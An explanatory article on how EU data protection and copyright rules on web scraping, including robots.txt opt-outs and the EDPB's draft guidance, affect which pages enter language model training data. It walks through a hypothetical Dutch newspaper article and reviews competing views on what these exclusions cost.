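# How Data Protection Law on Web Scraping Affects What AI Models Learn

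## How scraped web pages become training data, and where the law applies

Web scraping is the automated collection of content from websites. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, scrape enormous numbers of pages and train their models on the text. Many of those pages name or describe people, so in Europe the scraping falls under data protection law, chiefly the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Developers usually rely on the legal ground called legitimate interest, which does not apply if the rights of the people on the pages outweigh the developer's interest. To meet this condition, a developer may have to leave out some websites, honour objections from individuals, and mask or delete personal details.

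Each of those steps changes the text a model learns from. People disagree about how much these changes affect the finished model, and they often conflate what the law requires, what developers do, and what experiments show about the resulting models.

### From a web page to a model

Suppose a local newspaper in the Netherlands publishes an article about a vet named Ingrid Maas, who is retiring at 66. The article gives the street where her practice stood and a phone number for the colleague taking over, and it includes three paragraphs on how she treated foot rot in sheep.

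The data protection authorities of the EU countries issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board, or EDPB. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which went out for public consultation in July and may still change, divide scraping into four steps. The first is deciding what to collect. A targeted scrape collects only pages that meet set criteria, such as Dutch-language pages about farming. An untargeted scrape starts from a list of addresses and follows every link it finds, so a short list can grow to cover a large part of the internet. Programs called crawlers fetch the pages. Once any page on the list links to the newspaper, a crawler can reach the article, even if nobody at the developer has heard of Ingrid Maas.

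In the next step, extraction, the crawler copies the page to the developer's storage. For a plain article, it only has to fetch the page's code. If a site loads more text as the reader scrolls, the crawler has to imitate a browser and wait for that text, which is how it can also collect the comments under an article.

Software then cleans the pages by stripping out menus and formatting code, putting dates and numbers into a common format and removing duplicates. Duplicates are common because local papers often share stories, so the article on Ingrid Maas may appear on a dozen sister sites. Removing the extra copies saves computing time. It also protects her a little, since a model is more likely to reproduce a passage that appears many times in its training data. The EDPB lists deduplication among the measures against such reproduction.

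In the last step, the developer filters the text for quality and prepares what remains for training. Some filters are crude rules that reject text if it is too short or has too many symbols. Others are small models trained to tell readable prose from spam. If the article passes, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds it to the pretraining corpus, the large collection of text on which the model first trains.

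Some developers do not scrape web pages themselves. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes a huge archive of web pages that they can download and clean. *Who sets the consent signal* (Lawenda, 2026) describes this archive as the main source of web data for training AI models.

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. This is repeated across trillions of tokens. The article mostly makes a small contribution to the general patterns the model learns, such as Dutch grammar, how newspapers write about retirements, and some information about sheep. It is not stored in the model as a file. But models can also memorise passages or facts from particular documents and reproduce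 them, and the EDPB points out that personal data is difficult to delete from a model after training with current techniques. That is a large part of the reason the legal argument concentrates on the training data.

### Where data protection law applies

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. According to the European Commission's *Data protection explained*, separate pieces of information can also count if together they identify a particular person, and encrypted or pseudonymised data remain personal if someone could still use them to re-identify that person. If a placeholder replaces the name "Ingrid Maas", the age, trade and street may still be enough to identify her.

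The law covers every operation on such data, including extraction, cleaning, structuring and storage. A developer's duties therefore begin when the crawler copies the page, and they apply even if a quality filter later removes it.

Those duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, which may not be the one that ran the crawler. If a developer hires a scraping firm and gives it documented instructions on sources and categories of data, the EDPB would generally treat the developer as the controller. If the developer uses a dataset that someone else has already scraped, each party is in principle responsible for its own processing. Two organisations that set the collection criteria together share responsibility.

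A controller also needs a legal ground before it processes personal data. Article 6 of the EU's GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and legitimate interests.

Consent rarely works as a legal basis for scraping. Each person has to give it for a specific purpose, and a developer that collects millions of pages has no relationship with the people on them and usually no way to find them. Ingrid Maas may not even know that the article is online. On the EDPB's reading, she would not have consented to AI training even if she had posted the text on a public page herself.

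Contract also fails as a ground, because the person whose data the controller processes must be a party to the contract or have asked for steps towards one. If the newspaper sold the developer a licence to its whole archive, Ingrid Maas would not be a party to that contract. Three other grounds have little to do with a private company building a general-purpose model, which leaves legitimate interest. That ground applies if there is a legitimate interest, the data is needed to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

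US law has no general equivalent of this test. The legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts the European rules with two American rulings on AI training, both of which depended on fair use, a defence in copyright law.

### Copyright protects someone else

The newspaper may also object to the scraping under copyright law. Training usually involves copying, and copying a protected text normally requires the rightholder's permission. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Copyright Directive, made an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data to find patterns. Under Article 4, *Exception or limitation for text and data mining*, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose and keep the copy for as long as the mining requires.

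Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply where the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the open web means in a machine-readable form. Lawyers call this refusal a text-and-data-mining reservation.

It was unclear for years whether AI training counts as text and data mining, and the EU's highest court has still not ruled on the question. Szpunar (2026), the court's adviser in Like Company v Google, concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves copying. His reading of the mining exception favours developers. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that he considers training on protected works generally lawful unless publishers opt out. The judges may not decide the question in this case, because Szpunar also considers the questions about training hypothetical on the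 facts and gives some of his answers only provisionally.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for identifying and obeying reservations, with state-of-the-art technology where needed (Article 53(1)(c), in the European Commission's *Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Providers of most open-source models are exempt from some of Article 53's paperwork, but they still need this policy.

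Data protection law has its own right to object, which Article 21 of the EU's GDPR gives to anyone whose data a controller processes under legitimate interest. The person must give grounds relating to their own situation and may object by automated means. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *The right to object to processing of personal data* that controllers operating online must offer an online way to object.

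| | Data protection law | EU copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | The living person whom the page describes | The author, publisher or other rightholder |
| Who may object | That person, on grounds relating to their own situation | The rightholder, without giving reasons |
| By what means | A request to the controller, online if the controller works online | For open web pages, a machine-readable reservation |
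| What follows | The controller must stop using that person's data, unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims | The mining exception no longer applies, so copying needs permission or another exception |

Copyright and data protection law differ most in how they treat facts. Copyright does not protect facts, as the European Union acknowledges in the directive's preamble, so it does not stop a developer from mining the information that Ingrid Maas is 66 and has closed her practice. Data protection law does cover that information, because it is personal data. A complete rewrite of the article might avoid infringing the newspaper's copyright, but it would still contain her personal data.

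Her objection also concerns only a few lines, while the newspaper's reservation can exclude every article on the site from the training data, including the material on foot rot.

### robots.txt

Most reservations take the form of a few lines in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The file is much older than the dispute over AI. According to the workshop slides *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the webmaster Martijn Koster came up with it in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his site. It became a proposed internet standard only in 2022. The newspaper's file might look like this:

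```
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, has its own group of rules, which bars it from fetching anything. Every crawler without its own group follows the rules under the asterisk and may fetch anything outside the subscribers' section. Where two rules conflict, the longer, more specific one applies. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, also allows a crawler to fetch everything if the file is missing. If a server error prevents the crawler from checking the file, it must treat everything as off limits.

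All this suits the management of server traffic, but it is a poor tool for protecting privacy. The file can name crawlers and pages, but it cannot name a person or a paragraph. Whoever runs the server writes it, so Ingrid Maas has no say. The newspaper often has little say either, since, as Lawenda notes, shop platforms and hosting companies write such files for thousands of sites at once. The file also doesn't block access. Koster and colleagues describe the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor", and warn that listing a page in the file publicly reveals its location. Under the crawling rules, a missing file counts as permission, but the EDPB states outright that it is not consent under the GDPR.

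Even so, robots.txt now matters to both laws. The EDPB wants controllers to exclude websites whose operators clearly oppose scraping, including through robots.txt. A line that the newspaper wrote to protect its articles can therefore also keep Ingrid Maas's personal data out of a corpus.

The status of robots.txt in copyright law is unsettled, and the national rules and rulings that Lawenda collects differ. Germany accepts only machine-readable reservations of rights for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia prescribes no form. A court in Amsterdam ruled that a robots.txt file blocking only certain AI crawlers was insufficient, whereas the Budapest Court of Appeal treated robots.txt as a valid machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine. Newer signals are designed to be more exact. Content Signals, which the internet company Cloudflare introduced in 2025,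 let a site add "ai-train=no" to its robots.txt to refuse training without refusing search.

### Three ways an exclusion can change a model

Leaving pages out of the training data can reduce the total amount of text, change the mix of text, or remove particular facts. One of these effects can be large while another is small.

Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and a training budget of 2 trillion, the most its computing power allows. If opt-outs remove 8% of the corpus, 9.2 trillion tokens remain. That is more than four times the training budget, so the training run is as long as before. If the corpus had held only 2 trillion tokens, losing 8% would have left it 160 billion short, and the developer would have had to stop early or train on some text twice.

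Removing pages can change the mix of training data even if the total amount stays the same. Suppose news made up 1 trillion tokens, a tenth of the large corpus, and all the pages removed were news, leaving only 200 billion tokens of it. If the developer samples evenly from what is left, news falls from 10% of the training run (200 billion tokens) to about 2% (roughly 43 billion). The developer can correct for this by sampling news more heavily, and the remaining 200 billion tokens are just enough to restore the old share. But they come from fewer publications, which may differ in outlook or region from those removed.

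Particular facts are harder to replace. If the article about Ingrid Maas appeared on only one site and that site opts out, reweighting can't restore what it contained. Data protection law is meant to keep her personal details out of the training data, but the article's advice on foot rot is lost too, unless another page has it. A second copy on a sister site might have preserved the advice, but not if the developer removed duplicates before removing opted-out sites and kept only the copy from the site that opted out.

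## What the legitimate-interest test asks developers to leave out

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR sets three general conditions: the developer has a legitimate interest, the personal data is necessary to pursue it, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The GDPR does not list websites that a developer must keep out of a corpus. The practical instructions about websites, phone numbers and opt-outs come from regulators, who have interpreted these conditions for scraping.

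The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the legitimate-interest test applies to AI models in general and sets out what national authorities should check. Ireland's authority requested it because the national authorities had no common position. The draft guidelines on web scraping, which the EDPB adopted on 7 July 2026, apply the same test to scraping for generative AI and turn it into steps for developers.

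The opinion is final, but the guidelines are not. Their consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page still offered only version 1.0. The final text may take a while, as the EDPB took a year to finalise its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). In the meantime, developers have a four-page summary from October. It keeps the checklists but drops the legal reasoning, according to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026).

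### A legitimate interest and a need for the data

An interest is legitimate if it is lawful, clearly stated, and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud can qualify. General-purpose models are harder, because the developer may not yet know what people will use them for. In that case, the EDPB recommends describing the objective broadly, by stating whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation.

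The French data protection authority, the CNIL, received 62 responses to a consultation. Its reply, *Synthèse des contributions* (2025), records that some researchers and civil society groups considered "developing an AI system" too vague to count as an interest. The CNIL asked for much the same minimum description as the EDPB later did, and confirmed that a lawful commercial interest is enough. This condition therefore removes almost nothing from a corpus. The kind of interest matters later, in the balancing test, where the CNIL gives less weight to a purely commercial interest than to one that wider society shares.

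The necessity requirement has more effect on the data. The developer has to show that the processing serves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. If a model that involves no personal data could serve the purpose, the EDPB considers using personal data unnecessary.

This makes model performance legally relevant. If a developer trains one small model on raw pages and another on the same pages with phone numbers masked, and the two do equally well, the developer can hardly claim that it needs the phone numbers. The claim would be stronger if masking made the model much worse at its intended job.

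The test is less clear when filtering slightly reduces a model's performance. The draft guidelines compare the developer's plan with "equally effective" alternatives. But in a footnote to the 2024 opinion, the EDPB quotes an adviser to the EU's highest court who thought an alternative only had to perform adequately. If a filtered model scores 2% lower than an unfiltered one, a developer who plans to train on unfiltered data could pass the test under the first standard and fail it under the second.

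Neither reading rules out large datasets. The EDPB says developers may train on large volumes of data, as long as they leave out personal data they don't need.

### What to remove before and after the crawl

Controllers also have a separate duty, called data minimisation, to leave out unneeded personal data whatever legal ground they use. Most of the steps the EDPB derives from this duty come before crawling starts. The developer should map what personal data its sources contain, consider whether synthetic (artificially generated) data would do instead, and set precise collection criteria. For a farming assistant, the criteria might admit Dutch pages about livestock. They would exclude a newspaper's wedding announcements but could still admit the same paper's article about the vet Ingrid Maas because of its paragraphs on foot rot.

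The developer should then filter out categories of data it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations, if it can separate them from the rest. The EDPB also wants developers to entirely exclude sites that contain such data by their nature. Its main example is sites and social networks whose users are mostly minors.

Several respondents opposed compulsory filtering before collection, and one questioned whether effective filters existed. The CNIL answered that a developer who cannot filter out minors' data or sensitive data must exclude the types of site that inherently contain it. A developer with a weak filter therefore has to leave out more text, some of which it could keep with a better filter.

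Developers are also instructed to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping. Besides robots.txt, the EDPB mentions ai.txt, another file sites use for this purpose, and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to let people through and stop programs.

During and after collection, pattern filters can catch personal data that has a recognisable format. A Dutch phone number has ten digits and starts with 0, so a filter can find the number of the colleague who is taking over Ingrid Maas's practice. The same filter would catch the ten-digit ISBNs of many English-language books and miss Maas's name, age and street.

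For names, the EDPB suggests anonymisation or pseudonymisation where feasible. In its 2024 opinion, it also mentions replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones. It considers this particularly suitable when the actual content of the data doesn't matter to the processing, such as when training language models. A model can presumably learn how a newspaper reports a vet's retirement even if the vet's name is changed from Ingrid Maas to Anna de Wit.

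The duty to inform people can also lead developers to exclude data. A controller must normally tell people that it is processing their data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer collects forum and social media posts going back 20 years and cannot contact everyone in them. It may publish a general notice instead, but it must also protect people in other ways, such as by excluding pages that directly identify them. If a developer applied that measure to news sites, it would lose many articles, including the one about Ingrid Maas.

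All the early steps depend on the developer controlling the crawl. The draft guidelines don't cover data brokers that scrape the web and sell the results without training models themselves. In its October 2026 comments, EPIC, an American privacy organisation, called this a gap because brokers will not apply the steps that come before scraping. It also wants the EDPB to say more firmly that scraping for AI training is almost never legal. A developer that buys a broker's dataset can still delete pages before training, but only after the broker has collected the data.

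### What people can reasonably expect

The balancing test compares the developer's interest with the interests of the people whose data it collects. These people have an interest in controlling their data, and the EDPB also worries that people who feel watched will censor themselves. The huge scale of a crawl and the difficulty of removing data from a trained model both count against the developer. People's interests carry more weight when the data is more private, and the EDPB singles out financial data, location data and data about minors.

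A lot depends on whether people could reasonably expect this use of their data. The EDPB accepts that many people now know others may collect and reuse what they post, but it does not think they expect this in all situations or for all purposes. People are generally more likely to expect reuse of data they made public themselves. Ingrid Maas did not publish the article about her retirement, so this doesn't help the developer much in her case. Mentioning AI training in the developer's privacy policy is also not enough to show that people could reasonably expect it.

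Whether people could expect their old pages to be used for AI training depends on whether expectations are judged when the page was posted or when it was crawled. Some respondents told the CNIL that nobody could have known about this kind of processing before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The GDPR's preamble, which the EDPB quotes, refers to what a person can expect "at the time and in the context of the collection". If "collection" means the developer's crawl, someone who wrote a blog in 2009 may well expect AI training today, though they could not have expected it when they posted.

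The EDPB illustrates the role of robots.txt with two content-sharing platforms. In Example 4, users can reasonably expect developers to train AI on what they upload because the platform is open to everyone, does not prohibit scraping, and tells them that scraping may happen. In Example 5, users cannot reasonably expect this because the platform uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states on its site that it does not allow AI development with their data.

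In the usual case, a site has a robots.txt block, but its users have never heard of the file. According to the EDPB, technical barriers lower people's expectation of being scraped if they "are aware" of them. Read strictly, this means that a block users don't know about doesn't change what they expect. The CNIL seems to be stricter. According to *Development of an AI system*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, it holds that scraping in breach of a site's restrictions does not meet people's reasonable expectations.

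Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* asks how far a robots.txt file can express a person's wishes. Zyte sells scraping tools, so it has a stake in the answer, but the question is a good one because the site's operator writes the file and may block crawlers only to save server costs or sell licences. The case for respecting robots.txt is stronger under data minimisation, because the EDPB's instruction to skip sites that block crawlers does not depend on what their users know.

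### Duties and mitigating measures

If people's interests outweigh the developer's, the developer can add safeguards to reduce the impact on people and then weigh the interests again. The EDPB calls these safeguards mitigating measures and warns in both documents against confusing them with measures the law already requires.

If a developer's plan fails the balancing test, offering to delete bank details it never needed does not help, because it already had to delete them. Letting people opt out without giving a reason does count as a mitigating measure, because it goes beyond the right to object in Article 21. A developer that neglects a legal duty breaks the law even if the balance favours it, but it can leave out a mitigating measure that it does not need to pass the test.

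| What the EDPB asks for | What the developer does with the data | Duty or mitigating measure |
|---|---|---|
| Precise collection criteria | Crawls chosen sites, languages or topics instead of following every link | Minimisation duty |
| No unneeded categories of data | Filters out bank transactions or locations if it can separate them | Minimisation duty |
| No sites that inherently contain minors' or sensitive data | Blocks those sites before the crawl | Minimisation duty; excluding other very intrusive sites can be a mitigating measure |
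| No sites that oppose scraping | Obeys robots.txt and ai.txt, and stops at a CAPTCHA | Mitigating measure in the 2024 opinion, minimisation duty in the 2026 draft |
| No identifiers with a fixed format | Runs pattern filters for phone and social security numbers | Minimisation duty |
| Synthetic replacement | Swaps real data for generated data | Minimisation duty where feasible |
| Pseudonymisation | Replaces names with placeholders | On both lists |
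| Only freely accessible data | Skips pages behind a login | Mitigating measure |
| Limits on time periods | Drops pages from outside a chosen range of dates | Mitigating measure |
| Opt-out list | Skips the data of people who have registered an objection | Mitigating measure |
| Protection against memorisation | Removes duplicate passages | Mitigating measure |

The GDPR imposes the general minimisation duty, but the individual steps are the EDPB's view of how to fulfil it. The EDPB says in the main text of the draft that controllers "should" take these steps, but in the executive summary it says only that such measures "could" include them. The CNIL calls its comparable list mandatory.

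In 2024 the EDPB gave respect for robots.txt as an example of a mitigating measure, unless the necessity condition already required it. The 2026 draft lists it among the minimisation steps instead. If the final version keeps it there, obeying the file will not count as an additional mitigating measure. The CNIL made the same change in 2025, on the grounds that robots.txt and CAPTCHAs are now common and clearly express a site's opposition. It only recommends respecting objections in a site's terms of use, except where the terms bind the developer. One respondent had argued that developers have no practical way to find such objections.

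The EDPB's two lists also overlap. Pseudonymisation is on both, and the mitigating measures include promptly deleting unnecessary personal data, which the minimisation duty already requires. A developer therefore can't always tell from the guidelines which of its precautions will count in its favour.

The reasoning for excluding login-only pages is that people who post behind a login have not made their data freely accessible. The EDPB extends this to data that people don't realise is technically open, such as exact timestamps that a social network gives to a scraping program but doesn't show to ordinary visitors.

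An opt-out list depends on individuals coming forward. Someone gives the developer their username on a particular forum, and the developer leaves out that user's posts, ideally before the crawl. In 2024 the EDPB also suggested that developers wait a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object.

Many who responded to the CNIL thought opt-out lists were unworkable, since developers have no contact with the people concerned and can't easily tell whose data is whose. Some preferred a single public list, like France's register for refusing telephone marketing. Others objected that Article 21 already strikes the right balance, so letting people opt out without giving reasons goes too far. The CNIL kept the measure but doesn't require it in every case. The practical objection seems stronger to me than the legal one, because a name like "Ingrid Maas" may belong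 to several people, even though a username is easy to match.

### Two examples of the balance

In Example 6 of the draft guidelines, an organisation collects publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest, even though anyone could listen to the recordings.

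In Example 7, an organisation builds a text generator using only freely accessible sources in which the people concerned have manifestly made the content public. It limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. It also respects copyright, using only works that are in the public domain or whose rightholders have not opted out of text and data mining. The EDPB says that with these precautions the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

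Most real training corpora fall between these two. Example 7 shows what is enough, but the EDPB does not say that anything less would fail. As a minimum, it would be very demanding, because developers would have to leave out the newspaper article, which Ingrid Maas did not make public, even if the newspaper had no objection. The CNIL considered a similar requirement in its own guidance but dropped it as too restrictive, because developers would have to analyse what each user intended. It now recommends collecting only pages that anyone can open without an account, where people know they are publishing to everyone.

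If a publisher reserves its works, a developer that follows the copyright precaution in Example 7 will leave them out as part of its privacy assessment, even if the publisher's reasons are purely commercial.

### Special categories of data

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, political opinion or sexual orientation, unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies. The developer needs that exception in addition to a legal ground, so passing the balancing test is not enough. If the newspaper had written that Ingrid Maas was retiring because of Parkinson's disease, that detail would be health data. According to a court ruling that the CNIL cites, the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the controller was looking for it.

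One exception covers data that the person has manifestly made public, which Hogan Lovells say requires a clear and deliberate act by that person. Political views that a politician posts on their own campaign site would probably qualify, but a neighbour's online comment about Ingrid Maas's illness would not.

A large crawl will almost certainly pick up some comments like that, whatever filters the developer uses. To address this, the EDPB cites *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court about search engines. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to act once a person has asked it to remove a search result and it has checked the request, but it does not have to inspect the whole web in advance.

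The EDPB thinks a developer may be able to use the same reasoning for special-category data that it collects by accident. Four conditions apply:

- The scraping has relevant similarities to what a search engine does.
- The developer collects such data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the dataset contains such data, and how much, and so to prevent its collection.
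- The developer does what is within its power to stop the data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, the developer filters out special categories of data before the crawl and excludes sites that inherently contain sensitive data. After the crawl, it deletes any such data it finds, including in response to plausible requests. It then tests whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, filters the model's outputs and keeps monitoring them. Output filters keep sensitive data the model has learned out of its responses, but only the exclusions and deletions before training change what the model learns from.

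The weak point is the comparison with search engines. Search engines and AI developers both copy pages automatically and on a huge scale, usually without looking for anyone in particular. But several respondents told the CNIL that the court had considered search engines' role in informing the public, which in their view does not apply to developing AI models. Removal also differs, because a search engine can stop showing a link, but a developer cannot easily remove a fact from a trained model. The CNIL kept its interpretation. The EDPB requires "relevant similarities" but does not explain which ones count.

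The conditions are also in tension, because the developer has to show both that it cannot reliably tell what is in its data and that its measures for keeping special categories out are effective. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the EDPB admits controllers may not know what they have collected but does not always adjust its requirements to match. One civil society group drew the opposite conclusion in its response to the CNIL, arguing that if developers cannot tell the different kinds of data apart, they should not be allowed to process personal data from the web on a large scale.

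### Six sources put through the test

A developer building a general-purpose Dutch chatbot might consider six sources: an open blog, a news site that blocks AI crawlers, a patient forum, a social network behind a login, a public business register and a children's site.

The developer can keep the blog in its training data because the author, a retired baker, writes publicly about bread under her own name, and the site carries no objection to scraping. The developer should still run its pattern filters, which will remove her phone number, and ideally delete duplicate posts. One post mentions her brother's diabetes. Because he did not publish that himself, the developer must delete the detail when it finds it. Until then, the developer relies on the reasoning in *GC and Others*.

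The developer should leave out the whole news site, including its recipes and film reviews, because the 2026 draft treats the site's robots.txt file as clear opposition to scraping. The case would be less clear if the file disallowed only a few companies' crawlers and not this developer's. The EDPB asks developers to avoid sites that "clearly oppose" scraping, but does not say whether opposing some crawlers counts as opposing all of them.

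The patient forum is the easiest to rule out. It exists for people to discuss their health, so the developer could not call its collection of health data incidental or rely on *GC and Others*. Some patients may have manifestly made their own illness public, but the developer would have to separate their posts from those about a partner or a child. According to Hogan Lovells, the CNIL recommends excluding health forums by default.

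The developer should also exclude the social network, though for a different legal reason. The EDPB lists excluding login-only pages as a mitigating measure, so in principle a developer could collect them and rely on other safeguards. That would be hard to defend, because users who post behind a login have less reason to expect crawlers to collect their posts. The login may also count as a technical barrier against robots, in which case minimisation would already require the developer not to collect the pages.

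Whether to leave out the business register is arguable, because the draft guidelines support both choices. The EDPB recommends official sources, such as a government registry, to keep personal data accurate. But as a mitigating measure, it also suggests leaving out directories and registers where anyone can look up a person's name, address and contact details, because people may not realise how accessible these are. The developer could keep each company's trade and founding year and drop the names and home addresses of its owners, which a general chatbot hardly needs. Some personal data would still remain, since a sole trader's business may have a name like "Bakkerij J. de Vries".

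Whether a developer should exclude the children's site depends on what it contains. A message board where 11-year-olds talk about school must be excluded because it inherently contains minors' data. An encyclopaedia written by adults for children, with no accounts or comments, may contain no data about minors. The EDPB's example mentions sites used mainly by minors, but its reason for excluding them is the personal data they contain, and that reason does not apply to an encyclopaedia article about hedgehogs. If one site has both at separate web addresses, the developer could keep the encyclopaedia and block the message board.

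## Four views of what legal exclusions do to models

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the developer of the Dutch chatbot would keep the baker's blog and leave out the news site, the patient forum and the social network. People disagree about how that would affect the chatbot. Some expect hardly any difference, and others expect it to know less about local life or recent events. Data protection authorities expect it to do less harm to the people on those pages. A fourth group doubts that the law keeps much out of the training data.

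The four views sometimes concern different exclusions. Some of the statements below come from copyright disputes, and Meta's are about posts on its own platforms, which the draft guidelines on scraping do not cover.

### Exclusion costs little, because the web repeats itself

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues at EPFL and ETH Zürich compared small models trained with and without opted-out sites and found almost no difference in general knowledge (*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, 2025). They conclude that developers can already train good models "exclusively on data that respect web crawling restrictions" and recommend obeying robots.txt.

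Their definition of permitted data is strict. Common Crawl obeys the robots.txt file it finds when it fetches a page, but the site may add a block years later. The researchers therefore checked each site's file as of January 2025 and, if it blocked AI crawlers, removed all of the site's pages, however old. According to the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind this work, a site that blocks just one AI company's crawler, such as OpenAI's, counts as having opted out altogether.

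Fan and colleagues attribute the small loss to redundancy. When a large publisher opts out, many smaller ones that cover the same subjects remain, and blogs republish some of the missing articles. If Ingrid Maas's local newspaper blocks AI crawlers, a model can probably still learn how to treat foot rot from an agricultural college or another vet. The researchers accept that the argument is weaker for knowledge that only a few publishers hold, since their models lost some medical knowledge without the big medical publishers. They also leave open whether the loss grows in larger models or as more sites opt out.

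The same institutes have built a full-scale model, Apertus, to show that the approach works. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how they removed opted-out sites, personal data and toxic text before training it. In EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, project leader Martin Jaggi calls the model a "blueprint" for trustworthy AI, and his colleague Antoine Bosselut says it shows that generative AI "can be both powerful and open".

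Apertus's developers do not claim that permitted data is enough to build the best models. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), technical lead Imanol Schlag says that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". They aim to provide a model that organisations can rely on for ordinary work. The canton of Ticino, for example, uses it to translate sensitive government documents.

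### The cost is real, and it falls unevenly

In June 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked Meta to delay training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. Meta objected in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024) that without such posts, models "won't accurately understand important regional languages, cultures or trending topics", and it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience". Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) adds dialects, "hyper-local knowledge" and the different ways countries use humour and sarcasm.

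The argument is plausible because other sources may not contain this kind of text. A model can learn standard Dutch from an encyclopaedia, but people who write in the Groningen dialect probably do so mostly in posts and comments.

Neither post offers any measurements, however, and Meta's timeline weakens its case. In 2024, the company said it was not launching its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe because it lacked local data. But it launched the assistant there in March 2025, before it had begun training on Europeans' posts. Training on those posts may still have improved the assistant later. Meta also promised to honour every objection, so it was arguing against losing all Europeans' posts, rather than only those of people who object.

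OpenAI made a broader claim in a dispute about copyright. Its *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), written for a House of Lords committee in December 2023, said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The company argued that copyright covers virtually everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code, and that a model limited to books and drawings from more than a century ago would not meet people's needs.

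That claim is about using no copyrighted text at all, so it doesn't contradict the Swiss researchers, who trained on many copyrighted pages whose owners had not blocked crawlers. In the same document, OpenAI pointed out that websites could block its crawler.

OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) warns that if rightholders can easily reserve their works collectively, most copyrighted data may become unavailable for training. Only rich companies that already hold a lot of data could then train advanced models, and the UK might end up with less capable models than other countries. Because this is a forecast about how many rightholders will opt out, an experiment that uses the opt-outs of January 2025 cannot refute it.

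Researchers as well as companies have warned about opt-outs. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) studied the crawling rules of 14,000 websites for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group. They found that restrictions were rising fast, mainly on news sites, forums and social media. They expect training data to become scarcer, less representative and older if developers obey these restrictions. The data would age partly because a site that blocks crawlers today still appears in earlier crawls. Unless the developer also filters the older crawls, the corpus keeps the site's articles from 2022 but gets none from 2026.

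However, their own figures suggest that losing news data might not affect users much. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from the largest sites in C4, a widely used corpus, but fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT queries they examined seemed to be about news. But they point out that what a model learns from news may also help it answer other questions.

Longpre and colleagues also worry about academic researchers, who depend on Common Crawl's archive. Many sites block Common Crawl to stop AI companies from getting their pages there, which affects researchers too. Small developers also have to work out what the opt-outs mean. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026), which draws on eight interviews with people from projects such as GPT-NL, reports that the lack of standards makes opt-outs harder to comply with. This work takes up a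 small team's time even if the missing text makes no difference to the model.

The think tank Center for Data Innovation (2026) suggests that access to data may partly explain why US organisations produced 40 notable foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025 while EU organisations produced only 3. The gap is weak evidence for this, because US and EU organisations also differ in money and computing power.

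### Leaving text out can make a model better

Data protection authorities judge a model by its effects on people, so they can count some lost knowledge as an improvement. The EDPB gives two main reasons.

One view is that models leak personal data. If a model memorises this data, anyone who gets the model to reproduce it can use it for any purpose. A model may also infer new information about someone by combining what it learned about them with what it learned about others. Leaving a page out of the corpus prevents the model from memorising anything from that page.

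The other is that models make mistakes about people. If an old online directory still lists Ingrid Maas's veterinary practice as open, a model that learned from it might send a farmer to her after she has retired. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date for its purpose, and the EDPB applies this to a model's answers as well if developers expect it to produce personal data. The EDPB therefore recommends avoiding outdated aggregator sites, recording when each page was scraped and checking random samples for errors. Collecting less personal data also makes it easier to keep the rest accurate.

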